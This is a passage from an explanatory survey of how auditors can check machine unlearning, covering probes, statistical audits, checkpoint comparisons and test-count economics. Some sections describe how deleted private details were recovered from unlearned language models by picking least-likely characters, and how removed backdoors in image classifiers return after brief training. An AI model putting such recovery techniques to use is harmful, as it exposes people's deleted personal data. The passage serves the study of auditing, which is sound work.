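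Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared this shortcut with 13 other methods on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Twelve of the 14 methods, including the shortcut, reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.6% or less on both datasets. Accuracy therefore could not distinguish the shortcut, which had removed nothing, from the methods that had removed something.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested a similar trick in 45 cases across five families of open models. It subtracted 10 from the raw scores of the answers the model was supposed to forget, which divides their odds relative to any other answer by about 22,000. In 12 of the 45 cases, this was enough to pass the whole set of output tests.

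Output tests can still expose failures, particularly if the auditor knows how a retrained model behaves. *Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting* (2026) points out that a model that has never seen automobiles may classify them as trucks. Some unlearning methods suppress the answer "automobile" without reproducing this shift towards similar classes. An attack that examined the predictions for related classes found leaks in many methods that had passed standard evaluations.

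### Comparing each layer with retrained models

Researchers look inside a network with probes, which are small models, usually linear, trained to read information from the features of one layer. For example, they can freeze a digit classifier that has "forgotten" 3, then fit a new last layer using labelled images of all ten digits. If the new layer recognises 3s, the features must contain enough information to tell 3s from other digits. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) also examined features instead of outputs, and showed that a model can score badly on a forgotten class only because its last layer no longer fits its features.

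A probe can detect a class even in a model that has truly forgotten it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues retrained digit classifiers without any 3s and then fitted a new last layer, the classifiers recognised 95% of 3s, compared with 97.5% for the original model. Features that separate the other nine digits are evidently good enough to separate a tenth. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) similarly warns that using labelled examples of the forgotten class may teach the model a new category, even if little of the old one was left.

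The right target is therefore the score that retrained models get on the same probe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues train several models from scratch without the forget set, using different random seeds, and call the range of their scores the band. For each layer they then calculate

ProbeGap = | probe score of the unlearned model − average probe score of the retrained models |.

The table shows the results of removing cats from an image classifier. SalUn changes the weights most sensitive to the forget set by training them on random labels. The projection edit removes the directions in which a layer's features for cats differ most from its features for other images.

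| Model | Accuracy on cats | Accuracy on cats with a new last layer | ProbeGap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 85.1% | 19.3 |
| Retrained without cats (five models) | 0% | 65.8% (band 64.6% to 67.2%) | |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 7.2% | 83.3% | 17.5 |
| SalUn | 0% | 87.6% | 21.8 |
| Projection edit | 3.3% | 0% | 65.8 |

By its outputs, SalUn looks as good as retraining. Inside the network, cats are slightly easier to recover than they were before the unlearning.

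The backdoor experiments show that a probe can mislead an auditor who has no results from clean models for comparison. With a new last layer fitted to poisoned images, a model originally trained without the backdoor responded to one of the three backdoor patterns 58% of the time, and to each of the other two about 2% of the time. An auditor who found 58% in a developer's model, without that comparison, might conclude that the backdoor was still there.

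The result also depends on which layer and probe the auditor chooses. In one backdoor test, the edit changed only the last layer, and a probe on the features just before it brought the attack back to 94%, compared with 1.5% for a clean model. In the digit experiment, a method that encourages many weights to be zero fell inside the band when the researchers fitted a new last layer, but outside it when they measured how well the features separated 3s from other digits. No heuristic method was inside the band on every probe.

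Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, also compare unlearned models with a population of retrained ones, and find that the difference is often larger than the variation between independent retraining runs. This difference is less consistent on the retain set than on the forget set, so an auditor who probes only the forget set will miss part of it.

An auditor could set a fixed pass mark instead of allowing for the variation between retraining runs, but honest models may fail it. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, a model that had by construction kept everything in the retain set failed a fixed retention test in 41 of 45 cases. When the test allowed for that variation, a candidate could pass in only 15 of the 45 cases.

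A small ProbeGap is good evidence only for the probes the auditor tried, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues call it a diagnostic rather than a certificate. Computing it also requires retraining several models from scratch, while unlearning is meant to avoid retraining even one. A developer who had retrained those models could deploy one of them instead. For now, this makes the method more suitable for research on small networks than for auditing a large language model, and the researchers did not test any language models.

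### Erasing too much

In the cat experiment, the projection edit landed further from the band than any other method did, but in the opposite direction. Retrained models have features that distinguish about two-thirds of cats, but the edited model had none the probe could use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this over-unlearning.

The person who asked for deletion may not mind if the developer removes more than necessary, but doing so can reveal what was removed. If a model is unusually bad at recognizing cats, an inspector can see this from a single snapshot and infer what the developer removed. Similarly, if the owner of a disk full of random bytes overwrites one section with zeros, the zeros show where the deleted data were.

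The problem is worse for small deletions. If the edit removes at least as many directions as there are deleted records, it gives every deleted record exactly the same features, the average of those in the retained data. Other records, including ones the model was never trained on, vary around that average, so someone with the weights and a list of candidate records could pick out the deleted ones without access to the earlier model.

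### Recovering private details from a language model

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) used this kind of overcorrection to recover deleted information. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. Four differently worded questions about each detail gave 6,400 question-answer pairs. They fine-tuned two language models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, on these pairs until the models reproduced every answer exactly, and then applied five unlearning methods to selected details.

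The auditor in this experiment has the unlearned weights and knows which method the developer used. It also has the questions, and the answers with the private detail removed, such as "Angelina Miller's year of birth is". It does not have the deleted details or the earlier model.

Three of the five methods use gradient ascent, which makes the correct answer less likely. When asked for a deleted postcode, a model treated with one of these methods produced nonsense, so the deletion appeared complete. The auditor then limited the model's choices at each position to letters or digits, as the postcode format required, and picked the *least* likely character every time. This recovered nearly 97% of the deleted postcodes, because gradient ascent had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking.

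The 97% figure comes from a forget set with only five people's postcodes. The score counts matching characters, so about 29 of 30 were correct, which is still far better than guessing. Hu and colleagues also applied the procedure to a model fine-tuned without the deleted details, and its postcode score did not change. The success therefore came from traces of the deleted data, not from the restriction to valid characters.

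Another method, preference optimisation, trains the model to give replies like "I don't know". Here the auditor chose the *most* likely permitted character, because the training had taught the model to refuse without making the true answer unlikely. The table gives the average error for DeepSeek-7B, where 0 means every detail was correct.

| Detail | Error when asked directly | Error with restricted choices |
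|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |

For years of birth, an error of 0.03 means that the auditor was wrong by about seven months on average.

The fifth method, negative preference optimisation, was more resistant. It caused less forgetting to begin with, and restricting the choices reduced the error only slightly. But when the auditor listed the most likely postcodes, the closest one was consistently nearer the truth than the closest of an equal number of random guesses, so some information had survived, though not enough to identify the correct postcode.

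Hu and colleagues consider their recovery methods simple and far from optimal, so a stronger auditor could probably recover more. They also found that the settings most resistant to recovery often made the model much worse at other tasks.

The method has two requirements that a real audit might not meet. The auditor has to know whether to look for the least or the most likely characters, although it could try both and get two candidates per person. The auditor also needs the true detail to check a candidate against, so either Alice or the developer must supply the postcode she wanted removed.

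The results also depend on the data. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) audited language models on RWKU, a test of real-world knowledge, and TOFU, a set of biographies of invented authors. On RWKU, the method that looked best under ordinary questioning did much worse under auditing, while on TOFU auditing made almost no difference. Hu and colleagues modelled their data on TOFU and still recovered a lot, which suggests that a clean result may sometimes be due to a weak audit.

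Weights are most useful to an auditor when the developer has changed only the software around the model. If a developer filters the outputs, as CNIL allows until the next training run, or rewrites prompts to avoid a topic, the weights stay the same. An auditor can run them without the filter or the prompt rewriting and get the original answers.

### A test of the method instead of the model

Recovery tests show that something remains but do not measure how far a method falls short of a guarantee. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, designed an audit that puts a lower bound on ε, the parameter that limits how far an unlearned model may differ from its reference. It works as follows:

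1. The auditor divides some candidate data into batches and chooses half of them at random.
2. It trains a model on the retain set and the chosen batches, then runs the unlearning algorithm to remove those batches.
3. It examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches the model learned and then unlearned, and which it never had. It may abstain when it is unsure.
4. It repeats this with new random choices and counts the correct guesses.

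The auditor first runs the whole process another 50 times to learn what the model's confidence looks like in each case. If the unlearning is perfect, the auditor's guesses will be right about half the time.

A version with two batches shows how correct guesses become a bound. The model learned and unlearned either batch A or batch B. Under a guarantee of ε, both possible models must be within ε of the same reference, so they are within 2ε of each other. The auditor's chance of guessing correctly is then at most

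e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)),

or 88% when ε = 1. If the auditor does better than this over enough runs, ε must be more than 1. Sarmasarkar and colleagues set the confidence level at 95%.

They tested heuristic methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on text from Shakespeare's plays. They also tested a Hessian-based method, which uses the curvature of the training error to estimate how the weights should change. It has a certificate for convex models, whose training error has no separate valleys, but neural networks are not convex. The table's photograph results are for a randomly chosen forget set. The values in the last column are approximate and come from putting each bound back into the researchers' formula.

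| Method | Data | ε is at least | Correct guesses needed for this bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | Photographs | 81.5 | 66% |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | Photographs | 79.5 | 66% |
| Hessian-based | Photographs | 142.5 | 71% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | Shakespeare | 16.06 | 88% |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | Shakespeare | 0.17 | 56% |
| Hessian-based | Shakespeare | 4.18 | 71% |

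Bounds for heuristic methods were often above 50 to 60, which would make any guarantee meaningless. Even a bound of 80 does not require the auditor to identify each deleted photograph with near certainty, because the auditor made 3,000 guesses per run about single photographs, and being right two-thirds of the time over that many guesses is overwhelming evidence. For Shakespeare it made only 100 guesses per run, which is why the Hessian-based method has such different bounds on the two datasets although the auditor was right about equally often. The bounds are useful for comparing methods on the same data with the same test, but not for comparing datasets.

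When the deleted photographs came from largely different classes than the retained ones, the bound for the Hessian-based method fell from 142.5 to 10. The bounds for gradient ascent and fine-tuning were still above 80. A method's result can therefore depend heavily on what the developer deletes.

The certified methods had very small bounds. Model clipping limits the size of the weights and adds random noise during unlearning. Its bound was about zero, even with a guarantee as weak as ε = 100,000. Rewind-to-delete also had small bounds, which were consistent with its guarantee.

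The contrast between zero and 80 is partly due to the test. For model clipping, the auditor used six batches of 750 photographs each, which allow only 20 ways to choose half of them. By the researchers' formula, an auditor who guessed perfectly in all 100 runs could have shown only that ε was at least about 3.2, so the test could not have disproved a guarantee with a larger ε. The result is still encouraging because the auditor did little better than chance, even though 750 photographs together should leave a clearer trace than one.

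Sarmasarkar and colleagues asked how much of the gap between the guarantee and the measured bound came from a weak auditor. They tried two simple methods on convex problems, where theory gives clearer answers. With a guarantee of ε = 5, their best lower bounds were 1.45 for one method and 0.29 for the other. The true ε can therefore be much larger than a low measured bound, so such a bound cannot certify a method that has no proof.

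More importantly, the audit never examines the model that the public uses. The auditor has to know the starting weights and the order of the training data, and rerun training and unlearning 60 times for each heuristic method. This is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Even for a small model, a developer could submit a sound algorithm and deploy a model made with a different one, or run the sound algorithm but leave Alice's record out of the forget set. The audit checks the algorithm, as Thudi and colleagues say an auditor must, but not whether the deployed weights came from it.

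### Where the verdicts conflict

*Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit based on "proof of ignorance" that does not require a retrained reference, large numbers of practice models or changes to the original training. The paper reports that the audit reliably separated successful from failed unlearning in tests of ten unlearning methods on six datasets. *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang et al., 2026) also offers a standalone test, which distinguishes groups of records that were in the training data from groups that were not.

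The table compares Ye and colleagues' verdicts with the other evidence. They call methods that deliberately worsen the model "de-optimization", a category that would normally include gradient ascent.

| Kind of method | Ye and colleagues | Sarmasarkar and colleagues | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher- or Hessian-based | Fails, even with a formal certificate | Clear traces in photographs and text | |
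| De-optimization or gradient ascent | Fails and damages the model | Clear traces in photographs, almost none in text | Hu and colleagues recovered private details |
| Fine-tuning | Can succeed | Clear traces in photographs and text | Bhattacharjee and colleagues recovered cats well above the band |

Two very different audits reached the same conclusion about Hessian-based methods, which makes the evidence fairly strong. Their agreement also shows that an auditor should check whether a certificate's assumptions hold for the model. The evidence against gradient ascent is strong too, though less uniform. The low bound for Shakespeare could mean that the method worked there or that the auditor missed the traces.

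The two papers reach conflicting verdicts on fine-tuning, possibly because their audits set different standards. In Sarmasarkar and colleagues' tests, the photograph classifier correctly classified 59% of the deleted images and 53% of new ones after fine-tuning. An auditor might be unable to tell whether a model like this had been trained on any particular image, but still find a consistent difference across thousands of guesses. The term "fine-tuning-based" may also refer to different procedures in the two papers.

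The evidence against fine-tuning is more convincing for an auditor who must decide whether a model matches the retrained reference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that had never seen the deleted class, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues compared deleted batches with batches the model had never seen. Both groups found traces of the deleted data. An audit without such comparisons takes less work, but a pass is weaker evidence that the data are gone.

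## What an auditor gains by comparing successive checkpoints

An auditor who has the model from before a deletion as well as the one from after it can look for what changed. The argument that this is enough to verify unlearning has four premises:

1. The weights that the auditor inspects are the ones the developer deploys.
2. A real deletion changes the weights in a way the auditor can see.
3. No ordinary update produces the same kind of change.
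4. When the auditor sees this change, the influence of the deleted data is gone.

If all four are true, an auditor can prove whether the developer deleted the data by checking whether the weights changed in the right way. The auditor cannot tell from the weights alone whether they are the deployed ones, so we assume for now that the developer has handed over the right files.

Each of the other premises can fail in the four-number model. Deleting the 2 and the 8 leaves the weight at 5, so a real deletion can be invisible. The weight falls from 5 to 4 when the owner of the 8 leaves, but it also falls to 4 if nobody leaves and a fifth person joins with the number 0. If the owners of the 6 and the 8 both ask for deletion, the weight should fall to 3. A developer who removes only the 8 gets a weight of 4, so the weight changes in the right direction even though the 6 is still in the model.

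These failures could be rarer in a neural network, because the auditor can inspect far more than one weight. Researchers have begun to measure how often they occur.

### Measuring change inside the model

Developers can pass checks on a model's outputs without changing its internal layers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) therefore proposes Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), which runs the same images through the old and new models and compares the features their internal layers compute. The auditor needs software that reports these features accurately, but does not need the weights or the training records.

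RUV measures four kinds of change for each image:

- Activation route shift compares which units in a layer respond to the image. The less the old and new sets of active units overlap, the higher the score.
- Representation shift is the angle between the old and new lists of features, measured by cosine distance.
- Neighbourhood persistence gap compares the image's nearest neighbours among a fixed set of reference images. Suppose the ten nearest images in the old model and the ten nearest in the new one have six in common. The two lists then contain 14 different images, the overlap is 6/14, and the gap is 8/14, or 0.57.
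- Manifold rank drop measures whether the image has become less typical of its class. RUV ranks how close the image is to reference images with the same label. If it drops from the 60th percentile to the 20th, the score is 0.4.

These measures can disagree. If an update moves a group of similar images together, their features shift but they keep the same neighbours.

An update can also shift the scores of all images, deleted or not. RUV corrects for this by subtracting the average score of matched retained controls from the average for the deleted images. The controls are an equal number of images from the retain set, and they come from the same classes when the request concerns individual images. If the deleted images average 0.9 on one measure and the controls average 0.7, RUV counts only the 0.2 difference.

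To find out whether a difference of 0.2 is large, RUV uses permutation calibration. It mixes the deleted and control images, labels them "deleted" and "retained" at random, and recalculates the difference. After many repetitions, the auditor knows how large a difference chance alone tends to produce, and can express the real difference in standard deviations.

RUV then takes the second-largest of the four results as the score. If they are 6, 4, 1 and 0.5 standard deviations, the score is 4. The auditor scores every random relabelling in the same way and accepts the deletion only if the real score is higher than nearly all of the random ones. At least two measures therefore have to indicate a deletion, but they can be any two, which is useful because different unlearning methods leave different traces. Taking the largest result instead, which allows one unusual result to determine the score,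 reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 94.5% for deleted classes and from 95.7% to 90.1% for individual images.

Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on two collections of small photographs and one of faces, using full retraining and five unlearning methods that need less computation. On average, RUV accepted 98.9% of genuine unlearning runs when the request was to remove a whole class and 94.9% when it was to remove individual images. A run counted as genuine if the developer ran the method on all the requested data, whether or not the method worked well. All the models were image classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

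### Telling a deletion from an ordinary update

A high acceptance rate is useful only if RUV rejects models that have not unlearned the data. Zhou and colleagues tried four such cases:

| What the developer did | Wrongly accepted, class request | Wrongly accepted, individual images |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without leaving out any requested data | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Continued training on all the data | 1.1% | 5.3% |
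| Unlearned the same amount of other data | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Trained further on the data it should have deleted | 3.2% | 7.1% |

The first row is the most encouraging, because ordinary retraining can change almost every weight, yet RUV rarely accepted it as deletion. For individual images, RUV was about 18 times as likely to accept a complete deletion as to accept continued training on all the data. The matched controls account for much of this performance. Without them, accuracy fell to 84.2% for classes and 77.4% for individual images.

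None of these four cases adds new training data, but a routine update usually does. A developer might remove Alice's photograph in the same update that adds thousands of photographs of other people. Some of these may resemble hers and shift her features more than those of the controls. The experiments support the premise for updates that reuse the old data, but we don't yet know whether it holds for updates that add new data.

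### What each method needs to see

Other methods also compare the models from before and after a deletion but need different access. *TruVRF* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the company that supplied the training data has a contractual right to copies of both models. The supplier trains each copy a little further and measures how much the weights change. Weights usually change more when a model trains on a class it has seen less of, so if the developer has removed a class, training on that class should change the new model's weights more than the old model's.

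TruVRF can also estimate how much data the developer removed. The company trains practice models on different amounts of data, say 100 pictures of dogs, then 200, and so on up to 1,000, to learn how the amount affects how far the weights move. The estimates were off by between 4.8% and 8.2%. To check particular images, the company trains the new model on them and on images it has never seen, and compares how far the weights move. Average accuracy was over 90% for both classes and particular images. Accuracy was often lower when RUV's developers tested TruVRF against their own method. For individual images, TruVRF accepted between 76% and 92% of genuine deletions in those tests. Researchers have less reason to tune a competing method carefully, so the true figure may be higher.

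*TAPE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lets the person who asked for the deletion carry out the audit by comparing the old and unlearned models' outputs on their own data. They must first create practice versions of the unlearned model, which requires the old model's gradients, the calculated directions in which its weights would move in training. They use these versions to train another network to reconstruct a deleted image from the change in outputs. The closer the reconstruction is to the real image, the more information TAPE counts as removed.

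The audit therefore succeeds when a privacy attack succeeds. In one test with 20 deleted images, the reconstructions had a similarity of 0.973 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. In another test, with two images from a different collection, the similarity was 0.174. When the collection and unlearning method were the same, TAPE generally worked better for a single image than for several, because the change in outputs then came from only one record.

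| | RUV | TruVRF | TAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the old model | Internal features | Full copy | Outputs and gradients |
| Access to the new model | Internal features | Full copy | Outputs |
| Data | Deleted, retained and reference images | Deleted data and test data | The user's own data, including the deleted records |
| Extra training | None | Both models, plus practice models to estimate amounts | Practice models and a reconstruction network |

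RUV requires less than a full copy of the weights, and in one comparison it took 4.4 seconds, while TruVRF took 91. But all three methods require the old model to still exist during the audit, so anyone who wants evidence of deletion has to accept the risk of a leak until the audit is over.

### Real deletions that the auditor misses

When a comparison finds no change, the developer may have failed to delete the data, or the auditor may have missed the deletion. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, ruled out the first explanation by using only deletions they knew were exact. They trained 502 image classifiers on photographs of aircraft and pets, retraining without one chosen photograph at a time. They then tried to tell from the models whether the photograph had been left out.

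Many deletions went undetected at the permitted false alarm rate, even though the average membership inference AUC was better than chance. The retrained models were never trained on the deleted photographs, so poor unlearning cannot explain the missed detections.

Whether the researchers could detect a deletion depended on which features they examined. They started with the 36-dimensional part of the features that determines the classifier's answer. For 7.8% of the photographs, they detected the deletion only when they examined a wider set of features. For some of the others, they could not detect it in any set they tried. An auditor therefore can't rule out a deletion just because a model's answers haven't changed, and one who examines more features will still miss some deletions.

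The conditions favoured the auditor in one respect, because each retrained model started from the same weights as the original and saw its data in matching batches, which left little random variation to hide the deletion. Honest retraining from a different random start would make a single missing photograph harder to notice. But one photograph among thousands is close to the smallest deletion possible, and RUV did well when the request covered a tenth of the training data.

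### The same evidence, summarised in two ways

Some of these failures come from how the auditor summarises the evidence. Luo and colleagues trained a small model on all 256 pairings of 16 colours and 16 shapes, such as a red circle. They retrained it repeatedly, leaving out a different pair each time, and drew 1,020 samples from each model. They counted a deletion as reliably detectable if the auditor caught it at least 90% of the time and raised a false alarm no more than 5% of the time after any other deletion.

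None of the 256 deletions met this standard when the auditor counted colours and shapes separately, because removing the red circle has the same effect on the number of red objects as removing the red triangle. When the auditor counted colour-shape pairs in the same samples, all 256 met it.

The researchers also derived a minimum for how much information an auditor must keep. Suppose the auditor reduces each pair of models to *d* numbers, and calculates a score for each of *n* records as a weighted sum of those numbers. A record's score should be high when the developer has deleted that record and low when the developer has deleted another. Let ρ be the highest score that a wrong deletion can produce, as a fraction of the score for the right one. Then

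*d* ≥ *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ²).

With 256 records and ρ = 0.1, the auditor needs at least 73 numbers. The separate counts of colours and shapes contain only 30 independent numbers, so ρ cannot be lower than 0.172. In the experiment, these counts gave a ρ of 0.775, and counting pairs lowered it to 0.004.

For a fixed ρ below one half, a stronger version of the result shows that *d* must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. This growth is slow, and large networks have thousands of features per layer, so the bound alone does not rule out auditing them. It does rule out some very short summaries, such as one average score per layer, if the auditor wants to know which record was removed. The undetected photographs are a more practical concern than this bound.

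### Partial deletions that look complete

Even when the auditor sees a change and attributes it to the right request, some of the data may remain. Zhou and colleagues asked RUV to check a full request when the developer had left out only part of the requested data in retraining:

| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, class request | Accepted, individual images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
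| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 96.1% |

RUV can easily distinguish a developer who deleted everything from one who deleted nothing, but it is much less useful for distinguishing a complete deletion from one that is three-quarters complete. If an auditor considers these two equally likely, an acceptance raises the probability of a complete deletion from 50% to only 54% when the data to be deleted is a class, and to 60% when it is individual images. A developer could therefore pass the audit with Alice's photograph in the quarter that wasn't deleted.

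Luo and colleagues give a general reason for this problem. Suppose a request covers records 1 and 2, but the auditor's score responds only to the deletion of record 1. The score is then high when the developer deletes both records, and also when the developer deletes 1 and 3 but keeps 2. An auditor who checks the score only against unrelated deletions, such as records 3 and 4, will not discover this, because the score is correctly low in those cases.

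The effect was tested on the small colour and shape task, whose 16 pairs allow 120 different requests to delete two pairs. The aim was to keep the score for any wrong deletion below 25% of the score for the right one. This was possible for all 120 requests when the comparisons included only unrelated deletions, and for none when they included deletions of one of the two requested pairs. TruVRF's estimate of the amount deleted is meant to detect this kind of cheating, but with an error of 5% to 8%, it could miss a few surviving records in a large request.

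### A complete procedure that leaves the data behind

A developer can also apply an unlearning method to every record it was asked to delete and still leave much of those records' influence in the model. RUV accepted about 99% of the models in which SalUn had been used to remove a class, yet in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, cats were slightly easier to recover after SalUn than before. The two groups may have set SalUn up differently, so these results don't directly contradict each other. But RUV tests for a change specific to the deleted data, and either hiding or removing a class can produce one.

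Ideally, the auditor would check whether the new model resembles the retrained reference. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that removing even a tiny fraction of the data can cause retraining to learn a feature the original model never had, so checking that something has disappeared is not enough.

In the example, a model can predict the correct label from either of two signals. One is a simple shortcut that works for all the data. The other is a combination of two inputs that works for the retain set but gives the opposite answer for the forget set. The forget set is small, but its inputs are scaled so that the two groups cancel out exactly, and the original model therefore learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the combination becomes useful, and a retrained model relies on it almost entirely.

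An unlearning method that starts from the original model must both forget the old data and learn this new signal. Training on random labels for the forget set never reached the retrained model's balance between the two signals, even when combined with training on the retain set. Gradient ascent did reach it, but could take nearly as long as retraining. The data in this example are artificial, and ordinary deletions may rarely have such a large effect. But in experiments with image classifiers, retraining made some features disappear and others emerge to a similar extent, so an auditor who looks only for lost features would miss about half of the difference.

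### When two matching models train further

So far the auditor has compared one model from before the deletion with one from after it. A third checkpoint, saved after more training, might reveal something that the first two don't. Dolgova and colleagues prove that an unlearned model and a retrained one can give identical answers and then diverge after a single training step.

A model with one feature shows why. Its output is the feature multiplied by a weight. Suppose the retrained model has a feature of 1 and a weight of 6 for some input, and the unlearned model has a feature of 2 and a weight of 3. Both output 6. The developer now takes one gradient step on that input, changing only the weight. The models have the same error, because they gave the same answer, but the weight's change is also proportional to the feature. With a step size of 0.1 and an error gradient of 1:

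- The retrained model's weight falls by 0.1 × 1, from 6 to 5.9, so its output becomes 5.9.
- The unlearned model's weight falls by 0.1 × 2, from 3 to 2.8, so its output becomes 2 × 2.8 = 5.6.

In a real network, the last layer has many features, and the same effect depends on how similarly each model represents each pair of inputs. If these similarities differ between the models, an update on at least one of the inputs will make their outputs diverge. The proof covers only updates to the last layer.

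The researchers tested eight unlearning methods by using each to remove 20 of an image classifier's 100 classes. They froze each model's features and trained a new last layer on the retain set and half of the forget set, then tested the model on the whole forget set. Most methods had done well on standard tests just after unlearning. After this extra training, the models whose features differed more from those of retrained models also tended to differ more from them in accuracy.

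The researchers also trained a new last layer on each model to recognise 102 kinds of flower. A retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, reached 89.7%, as did models treated with a method that hardly changed the original features. Models treated with SalUn reached 80.4%, and those trained on random labels reached 75.5%. This test is good at detecting damage from unlearning, but it cannot show that the forget set is gone, because the original model does almost as well as a retrained one. Restoring the features that SalUn's models lacked recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the missing features caused the loss.

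### A backdoor that comes back

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a more striking case of returning behaviour after removing backdoors from image classifiers by editing a single layer. After an edit to the last layer, three kinds of hidden pattern worked 1.5%, 7.8% and 5.5% of the time. They then trained the edited models for one step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images, and the patterns worked 97%, 100% and 76% of the time. In a model that had never had a backdoor, the patterns worked only 1% to 2% of the time after the same training, so the extra step had revived the backdoors rather than taught them from scratch. When the edit was in a middle layer, the backdoor took about five steps to return, and across all the tests it took between one and ten.

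This shows that a behaviour can seem to be gone while the features it depends on remain. It does not show that the edited models were worse than the retrained reference, which also kept the backdoor because most of the poisoned images were still in the training data.

An auditor also probably would not see such a return by waiting for the developer's next checkpoint. The extra step used poisoned images, and an honest developer would not normally train on those or on data it had just deleted. But an auditor who has the weights can train a copy of the model instead of waiting, as in TruVRF. The evidence then comes from this further training, so the auditor needs to collect the weights only once.

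Forgotten behaviour may return in a later checkpoint for several reasons. The developer may have left the old features in place, as with the backdoor, or put the deleted records back. It may also have added new, legitimate data of the same kind. For example, a classifier that has forgotten cats will recognise them again if the developer buys a new collection of cat photographs and trains it on them. The auditor may not be able to tell from the checkpoints alone which of these happened.

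Later checkpoints matter more when a model undergoes several deletions in sequence. Dolgova and colleagues point out that each deletion starts from the model the previous one produced, so a difference that had no visible effect at first may influence later results. An auditor who approved the first deletion because the outputs matched might then have to reconsider.

### How many tests to run

Repeating an imperfect test seems an obvious way to improve it. Lin and colleagues model an auditor who runs *m* independent tests and follows a zero-tolerance rule, under which a single failed test is enough to find the developer in violation. If each test detects a violation with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of them does is

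1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

Five independent tests that each detect 30% of violations will together detect 83% of them (1 − 0.7⁵). But if each test also wrongly flags 5% of honest developers, the five together will wrongly flag 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

| Independent tests | Violations detected | Honest developers wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |
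| 20 | 99.9% | 64% |

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 developers have failed to unlearn. With one test, an auditor finds 30 of them and wrongly accuses 45 honest developers, so 40% of the accusations are correct. With five tests and a zero-tolerance rule, under which one failed test is enough for an accusation, the auditor finds 83 violators but wrongly accuses about 204 honest developers, so only 29% of the accusations are correct. If the auditor required two failed tests out of five, it would find 47 violators and wrongly accuse about 20 honest developers. The zero-tolerance rule is therefore better suited to a first screening than to deciding whether to impose a fine.

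The 30% figure may be too optimistic for a developer that unlearns fairly well. Under certified unlearning, a test that wrongly fails 5% of retrained models can fail at most 5% × e^ε of unlearned ones, ignoring δ, so detecting 30% is possible only if ε is at least 1.8. Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor can do better. Their formula gives about 30% detection at ε = 0.3, but one of the two inequalities behind their analysis limits detection to about 7% at a 5% false alarm rate. Five independent tests would then detect about 30% of such cases, not much more than the 23% of honest developers they would wrongly fail.

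### Why snapshots of one model are not independent

The calculations above also assume that each test's errors are independent of the others'. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the same model may make correlated errors, which would reduce the benefit of running more tests.

Each snapshot usually starts from the weights of the one before, and most of the training data stay the same, so errors in a test are likely to recur. If Alice's photograph closely resembles her sister's, which is still in the retain set, a test may wrongly report that Alice's is still there, and it will probably do so at every inspection. Similarly, an auditor who looks only at the last layer will keep missing traces in earlier layers.

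In the extreme case, the test detects the same 30% of violations at every inspection and never detects the rest, so five inspections detect no more than one. If the false alarms also always concern the same 5% of honest developers, the false alarm rate stays at 5%. The errors on real snapshots probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so five inspections would detect between 30% and 83% of violations. The auditor cannot tell where in that range the true figure lies without measuring how the errors are related.

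Retraining from a new random start reduces the overlap, but the retain set and the auditor's method stay the same. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues got around this by repeating training and unlearning dozens of times with new random choices. An auditor can learn about the algorithm from those repetitions, whereas five checkpoints from one developer all come from a single history.

Collecting more evidence from each model can make the verdicts worse if the decision rule is poor. In the colour and shape experiment by Luo and colleagues, two rules for interpreting the same counts both worked for all 256 deletions when the auditor drew 1,020 samples. With 8,192 samples, one rule still worked for all 256, but the other, though it detected every real deletion, raised too many false alarms to meet the standard for any of them.

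### How a developer responds to inspections

A developer may unlearn more carefully if it expects to be inspected. Lin and colleagues treat this as a game in which the developer chooses ε and the auditor chooses the number of tests. A smaller ε means better unlearning but a less accurate model. If the auditor keeps the number of tests secret, the number that maximises expected fines minus the cost of testing is

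*m* = (1/ε) × ln(*p*ε/*c*),

where *p* is the fine and *c* is the cost of one test. If *p*ε is no greater than *c*, testing does not pay and the auditor does none. With a fine 100 times the cost of a test, the best number is about eight tests when ε = 0.5, five when ε = 1 and three when ε = 2.

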